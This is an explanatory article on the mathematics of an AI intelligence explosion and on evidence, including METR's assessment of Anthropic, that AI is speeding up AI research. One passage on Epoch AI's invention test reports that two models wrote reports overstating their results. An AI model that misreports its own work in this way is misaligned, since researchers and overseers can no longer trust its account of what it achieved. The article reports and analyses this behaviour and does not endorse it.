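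If *r* is 2, a system that is twice as able improves four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. The next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Any number of doublings takes less than two years in total, so *A* passes every finite level within two years. Any *r* above 1 also gives a finite date, although it may be far away.

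| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until *A* is infinite, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | 145 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 years |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity. He showed that the date moves later as *r* falls towards 1 and disappears only when *r* reaches 1. This makes the date very hard to calculate. Even if AI followed the equation exactly, a forecaster who measured *r* as 1.1 when it was really 1.01 would put the date 130 years too early.

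### Growth that is faster than exponential but has no date

In this equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that this happens only because the equation uses a power of *A*. Suppose instead that *A* grows in proportion to *A* log *A*, where log *A* is roughly the number of digits in *A*. The percentage growth rate then rises as *A* gains digits. If *A* is 10 at the start and 100 after one year, it is 10,000 after two years and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but *A* is finite on every date.

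To find out whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite time, Ord adds up the time needed to climb through every level of ability. If *A* grows at the rate *f*(*A*), the total is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level to infinity. With *A*², the doubling times are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they never add up to more than 2. With *A* log *A*, they shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on.

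Moravec found that a small change, squaring the logarithm, is enough to bring the date back. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the version without a date because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

AI research might follow *A* log *A* if each AI researcher learned a little from all the others, so that each one's contribution grew with the log of their total number. But any duplicated effort, or new ideas becoming any harder to find, could easily stop research from following *A* log *A*. Ord says the possibility would be a minor point if AI development were a continuous process.

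### Generation time

All these equations assume that each gain in ability speeds up research immediately. But developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. In audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, the generation time is about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps too short for people to notice. For AI, it can be months or years.

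With this delay, *A* never reaches infinity. Suppose *A* starts at 1, each generation adds *A*² to it, and a generation takes a year. The first values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of the equation reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the version with generations has only reached 2. The version with generations stays finite because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. This would still be true if the gains per generation were larger, or if the generations were shorter but had some minimum length.

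Ability can therefore reach infinity only if generations keep getting shorter without limit, and they have to shorten quickly enough. Ord proves that there is a date of infinite ability if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first condition, that the generation times have a finite total, the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many ever-shorter stages of a journey. If it fails, only finitely many generations are over by any given date, so their combined gains are finite. The second condition is that the gains have no finite total, since otherwise ability would stay below a ceiling even after infinitely many generations. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations fit in before a certain date, and ability passes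 every level before then.

Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, and each multiplies ability, *A*, by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with more than 600 digits. It never becomes infinite, because the generation times have no finite total.

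In the other example, the generations shorten very slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 years, but the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to ability. The system's ability reaches infinity after about 101 years, but at the end of year 100, seven months before that date, it is still only about 500. We can therefore infer very little from the existence of a date about how powerful a system will be in the meantime.

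People who follow AI usually pay more attention to doubling times, which can mislead because they combine the length of a generation with the size of its gain. If each generation gains enough, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, and there is still no date at which ability becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of ability that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If each month is one generation and the pattern continues, ability is about 310 times higher after a year but never becomes infinite, though an economist who relied on the standard equation might have taken the rising percentages as a sign that it would.

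### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, calculated a date for infinite AI four decades ago. Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do all the research, and every two years once machines have doubled the size of the research community. Each dollar then buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. In his equations, *c* is the size of the community, counting people and machines, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending:

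amount *c* gains per year = *R* × *x*

proportional growth of *x* per year = 0.1733 × *c*

Both *c* and *x* start at 1. If *R* is also 1, developers spend enough in a year to match the human research community at the starting price, and *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years. If they spend a tenth as much, it takes 11.11 years, and if they spend a hundredth, 21.51. Solomonoff estimated that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a brain would cost $100 million by 2025. If developers then spent $10 million a year, they would reach what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in around 2036.

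He did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Ord gives a simpler version with explicit generations. Suppose computing speed has been doubling every two years and AI takes over the research. Each doubling makes the artificial researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

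The time each doubling takes can shrink somewhat more slowly and still lead to a definite date. Moravec found that this happens if the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on. If the first generation takes two years, the date comes after about 3.3 years. If later generations are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, and so on, the date never comes.

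Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because it takes that long to train and test a new system.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time taken with no minimum | Time taken with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 months | 42 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 months | 47.5 months |
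| 10 | 1,024 times | 34 hours short of 48 months | 51.5 months |
| 20 | About a million times | 2 minutes short of 48 months | 61.5 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 48 months | Never |

If no doubling can take less than a month, growth becomes exponential after 46.5 months, and there is no longer a date at which speed becomes infinite. But speed then doubles every month, which is about a 4,100-fold increase each year. Progress that used to take two years takes one month. That is easily fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion, so an explosion does not need a mathematical singularity. How fast growth becomes depends heavily on the minimum doubling time. With a minimum of six months, growth would settle at only fourfold a year.

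A minimum doubling time also limits the value of a lead. Without one, a developer six months ahead reaches infinite speed when its rival has completed only three doublings. With a one-month minimum, the leader is never more than six doublings ahead. That is still a huge advantage, but the rival reaches the same speed six months later.

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of self-improvement takes. Developers can redesign the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. A better way of training the model takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest changes affect only a small part of AI development. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools and instructions will probably run out of useful changes soon if the underlying model stays the same.

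### Infinity on one scale and 100 percent on another

A date of infinite ability also depends on what *A* measures. Intelligence has no agreed measure, and Ord notes that economists often avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power. In their models, an explosion produces an ever-larger workforce of AI researchers who need not be any cleverer. Ord regards this as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

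Agreeing on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent would not settle how far apart to place them. Chess ratings, for example, are based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress can be a straight line on a chart of ratings and an exponential curve on a chart of odds. A claim that AI is improving exponentially, or faster, therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

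Whether there is a date depends less on the scale. If a number goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching from ratings to odds can't create or remove a date. But other changes of scale can. Engineers often describe a machine by how long it runs, on average, before it fails. Suppose an AI system's failure rate falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
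|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column follows the same kind of curve as von Foerster's population and reaches infinity in year 5, when the system merely stops making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord compares this to the infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape, in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

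METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, has a similar problem. It measures the length of the computer tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Ord points out that a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task, however long. It might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Efficiency has a related weakness, because unlimited computing power might not help with work whose quality a computer cannot check.

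*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an online introduction to an interview with Ord, lists 14 common mistakes, including "extrapolating trends with no clear finish line". Forecasters can easily make this mistake with a chart of time horizons. They can extend the trend line for years, but someone still has to decide what time horizon an AI would need to replace an AI researcher.

### Ceilings and phases

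Ord expects real growth to leave the curve before it reaches infinity, and he lists several ceilings that could stop it:

- There may be a limit to intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- There may be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support. The solar system has one star, and expansion to others would be slow.
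- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of what other designs could do with the same computing power.
- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it even sooner.

Reaching a ceiling first would not necessarily end the contest, because these ceilings could be at very different heights. If the leader's explosion stopped at the best possible neural network, a rival that began later with a better design could end up with a more capable system.

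Ord thinks it quite plausible that AI ability will grow in four stages. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time to produce and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This scenario assumes that each generation improves ability by a constant percentage.

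Someone who wanted to date the explosion could choose the beginning of the speed-up, the moment when AI runs the whole loop, or the time when generations stop getting shorter. Sandberg found that some writers use "singularity" for another point, when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. People living through it could identify that point only in hindsight, because a slowdown might be temporary. In Ord's account, each phase merges gradually into the next, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of these dates.

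The world's population also had a minimum generation time. On von Foerster's curve, it would have had to double in about 13 and a half years from 2000, and in about three and a half years from 2020, which is less time than a child takes to grow up. According to Sandberg, a later version of the model removed the infinity by accounting for the limit on how fast humans can reproduce. But the population left the original curve long before it reached any biological limit. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. AI's growth could likewise slow for a reason that no one has modeled, well before it reaches any of Ord's ceilings.

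Ord told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem rules out only the most extreme kind of growth, so that judgement does not follow from it. Ord also warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

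### What a stretch of data can show

Measurements can't establish whether ability will become infinite at a particular date, because that depends on the entire future course of its growth, and data covers only part of it. Ability might grow at a rate proportional to *A*² until it had risen a thousandfold, and then at a rate proportional to *A*. Every measurement before the change would fit an equation in which ability becomes infinite at a particular date, but this would never happen. Ability could also grow slowly for years before it entered a range where feedback was much stronger.

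The example with the one-month minimum has the same problem. For the first 46.5 months, the doublings are identical whether or not there is a minimum. An observer who believed there was none would have predicted infinity at month 48, and all the evidence until six weeks before that date would have fit the prediction.

Measurement errors make this harder still. Suppose one developer's AI has an *r* of 1.02 and another's has an *r* of 0.98, and both take 12 months to double in ability the first time. The tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold increase, takes 10.6 months for the first AI and 13.6 for the second. The first AI's ability would reach infinity in about 73 years, while the second's never would. Nobody can currently measure AI's ability accurately enough to tell the two apart early on.

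People who agree on the shape of a curve can still disagree widely about when it reaches infinity. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer with an interactive version of von Foerster's model, gives a slightly different exponent that moves the infinity from 2026 to around 2100 and still fits the population data reasonably well. Almost 2,000 years of population estimates could not rule out a date more than 70 years later, and records of AI progress cover a much shorter period. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) also describes a curve that "might be mistaken for exponential" shortly before it goes to infinity.

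Economists estimate *r* as an elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of progress that follows from a 1 percent change in ability. Ord still accepts these estimates as limited evidence, for an explosion if the elasticity is above 1 and against one if it is below 1. He would also want to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink.

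Generation times are easier to observe than intelligence, because a company knows when it began work on a model and when that model began to help with the next. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report generation times for both a model's initial training and the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. If AI development followed the example with the one-month minimum, the reports would show generations shortening from six months to one in less than a year. People could then agree on roughly when the explosion happened, though they could not have calculated the date in advance.

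A regulator could also choose an exact threshold, such as the first generation completed in a month, and record when each developer reached it. This would satisfy the first condition for a finishing line. But people would have chosen the threshold for convenience, and the equations would not rule out a second developer crossing it six months later.

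## Whether AI now speeds up its own development enough

AI already helps people build better AI. For progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or chips, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for this to happen, and compared the result with the few relevant figures that AI companies publish.

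### How strong the feedback has to be

Their model is a loop. Research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research. Each of these links has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research to capability > 1

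The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. It accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Research effort includes all inputs, such as people, AI systems and the computing power for experiments.

Suppose a discovery raises efficiency by 10 percent. If the product is 1.2, the better models that result do enough extra research to raise efficiency by about another 12 percent, then by 14.4 percent, and so on. If the product is 0.6, the further gains are 6 percent, 3.6 percent and 2.2 percent, and they soon become negligible.

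Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score. They estimate the response of capability at about 6.5, based on how scores rise with computing power, so doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points.

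The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The best available estimate is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded, which makes the product about 0.6. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

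Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the figure covers only the staff's own work, while research also depends on computing power. But the latest points have probably helped more than the earliest ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So even if the average since early 2025 is 9 percent, the current figure could be well above that.

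The 15 percent figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and the threshold depends heavily on which one is used. The table assumes that research effort triples every year and that capability responds as before.

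| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest of these estimates, 9 percent would already be enough. But if total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, companies are putting in more for the same progress, so the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. It is a reasonable best guess that feedback is still too weak, but the published numbers are not enough to establish this.

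The product can also rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and they think it likely because AI will be better at some parts of model training than at others.

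### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI can speed up its own development without being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving much more slowly at running a company or treating patients.

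They expect a narrow acceleration to come first, in work whose results a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. Long-standing mathematical problems might be solved while messier fields hardly change. The acceleration could also become broad. For example, a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, as people do.

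Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with clear goals, so it measures narrow capabilities better than broad ones. It is enough to test whether AI speeds up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence that the growth of the economy or of a country's military strength will speed up at the same rate.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

A researcher with a promising idea usually has to test it by training a model. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

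They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, researchers can manage with less computing by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the work. At 0, adding researchers doesn't help unless they can also run more experiments.

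Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether thinking can replace computing, and got opposite answers from two economic models. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing. When they counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its leading models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their economic model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean thinking could not replace computing. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the leading models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

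If the estimate of 2.58 is right, a software explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If the true figure is close to 0, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next one proportionally easier. If improvements did work that way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

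They cannot tell from their data which model is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. An incorrect ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed the same from year to year, but it could badly distort the second result if the true ratio had changed.

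AI might also ease the bottleneck itself. A company needs fewer large experiments if it can predict their results from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's model holds that skill fixed, but an AI that was much better than people at such predictions would get more out of the same chips.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Direct evidence has to come from inside the AI companies. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

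Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would speed up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher would get about 2.8 times as much done (the square root of eight). Research also needs computing power, so the company's research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

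AI may also write more code than the job requires. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the gain per researcher is about twofold. Kwa notes that researchers also build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, and he expects the full figure to be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and writing.

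Surveys give larger and less reliable numbers. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who worked without it but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He considers that very unlikely. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already judged a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Developers in METR's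 early trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks, and they do best when someone else sets the goal. In one test, a model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The rapid rise on an unchanged test is better evidence of progress than the multiple itself, which depends on how inefficient the original code was and does not mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast.

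A more open-ended project asked whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments, closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

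Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed several Claude models the work up to each of those points. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggested next step with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

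The test favoured the models because the researchers had gone wrong in every case. Anthropic ran it again on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. A system running its own research would face both situations without knowing which it was in, so it would need to recognise good directions as well as avoid bad ones. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is a sign of better judgement, though the judge was also a copy of Claude.

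Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because good research judgement can't come from more data and computing, or because chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely, since no ability it measures has levelled off yet. In the second, AI automates most of the work while people still choose directions and check results. Anthropic thinks current trends lead to this future, and it has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and the pace of progress depends largely on computing power.

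These scenarios differ in how much of the work people still do, but that alone does not determine whether acceleration sustains itself. The product of the three elasticities could exceed 1 while people still chose every research direction. It could also stay below 1 after AI had taken over the research completely, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

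The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from an outside assessment of Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

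The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might be because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

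Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. But newer models that Anthropic uses internally make a lasting increase in that rate much more plausible. Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

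METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It found that AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at the company told METR they saw "signs of life".

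Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Several of these would help to calculate the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

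METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more credible, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

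Anthropic's own reporting gives a reason to want such outside checks. In a document published in August, the company said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

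### What a doubling of the pace implies

AI can double the pace of algorithmic progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Suppose the product of the three elasticities is 0.5, so each gain in efficiency leads to another half as large. An initial gain of 10 percent becomes 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 percent in total. Algorithms would improve twice as fast as without the feedback, but the pace would then level off, and it would last only as long as companies kept adding researchers and chips.

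Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless finds the result alarming. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument is that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training computing. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
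2. Better algorithms come from both researchers and experiments. If the two matter about equally and experiments do not increase, researchers' output must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold gain.

Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That tenfold speedup is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from their newest internal models. She writes that if each improvement speeds up the next as strongly, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

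Tenfold is much more than the 2.5-fold that Kwa estimated a few months earlier. Internal models have improved since then, and Kwa counted only help with coding. But the gap could also mean that something other than AI labour has contributed a lot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that the missing contribution is computing power for experiments. When researchers can test more ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy more computing power. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling progress with the same computing therefore requires labour to become about 3.5 times as productive. Doubling both labour and computing would also double progress, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration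 is below half.

This can be true even though METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, because the computing that companies use for experiments is separate. Acceleration that depends on buying more chips for experiments is not self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, even if AI makes the chips worth buying.

### A test of invention

A model could score better on tests and speed up coding without being able to come up with an important new idea. Epoch AI tested for that ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results.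 Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

This result contrasts sharply with the 97 percent that Claude's agents reached on weak supervision. It covers only one invention, and a method that took people years of background work may be an unusually hard target. Still, it supports the view that AI's help is uneven, and that progress might slow again once AI has made the improvements it is good at finding.

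Anthropic responds that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something bigger and fixing what breaks. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up research for several years without producing an idea that important. How long the acceleration lasted might then depend on whether people or later models came up with the next one in time.

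### Two sceptical readings

METR's assessment, published in November 2026, is strong evidence that progress was accelerating, at least at one company. Two months earlier, Naam could still argue that it was not. The assessment does not completely refute that claim, because the estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included and to 1.1 under some methods.

His other point, that AI can automate only short pieces of research, has held up better. The length of the tasks that models can complete about half the time has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 managed software tasks that take people 12 hours. But a research project also requires deciding which tasks are worth doing and noticing when an approach has failed, and Epoch AI's test suggests that models are still poor at this. The feedback could pass the threshold anyway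 if people became fast enough at joining the pieces together.

Garicano and Imas reported in November 2026 that each unit of progress was becoming more expensive. This is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration sustains itself, because a company can make progress faster simply by spending more, and will slow down again when its spending stops growing. Tadepalli's argument about experiments is consistent with this.

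Rising costs do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, however. The return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Even with a return of 1, companies have to triple their research effort every year to keep tripling efficiency, so each step costs more than the last. The product can still exceed 1 if better models supply the extra effort without extra people or chips. Garicano and Imas's finding does not establish how much of the added cost pays for inputs that AI could replace.

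AI can also help pay for its own development, because more capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose, which would happen even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

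A loop that runs through revenue is also slower than one that runs through software, because it requires building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In their model, the revenue loop can also produce acceleration, but people outside the AI companies have many more chances to stop it.

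### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The least understood of the three elasticities is how much a more capable model raises research productivity. The ideal trial would compare teams that use AI with teams that do not, but METR has found that developers are now too reluctant to work without AI for such a trial to work. A company could instead randomly assign teams to its newest model or the previous one and compare how much useful research they produced. If the newer model scored two points higher and raised research productivity by 10 percent, the gain would be about 5 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. If it raised productivity by 40 percent, the feedback would probably be past the threshold, unless the return to research had fallen.

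To measure the return to research, outsiders would need companies to disclose how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much they spend on people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Spending on these AI systems is probably growing the fastest of the three, and outsiders have almost no data on it.

The dispute over computing power needs a different experiment, in which teams get random amounts of labour and computing. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies instead ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice both. If managers said that doubling their researchers would barely help without more computing, the bottleneck would be real. Such a survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but managers make these choices whenever they set a budget.

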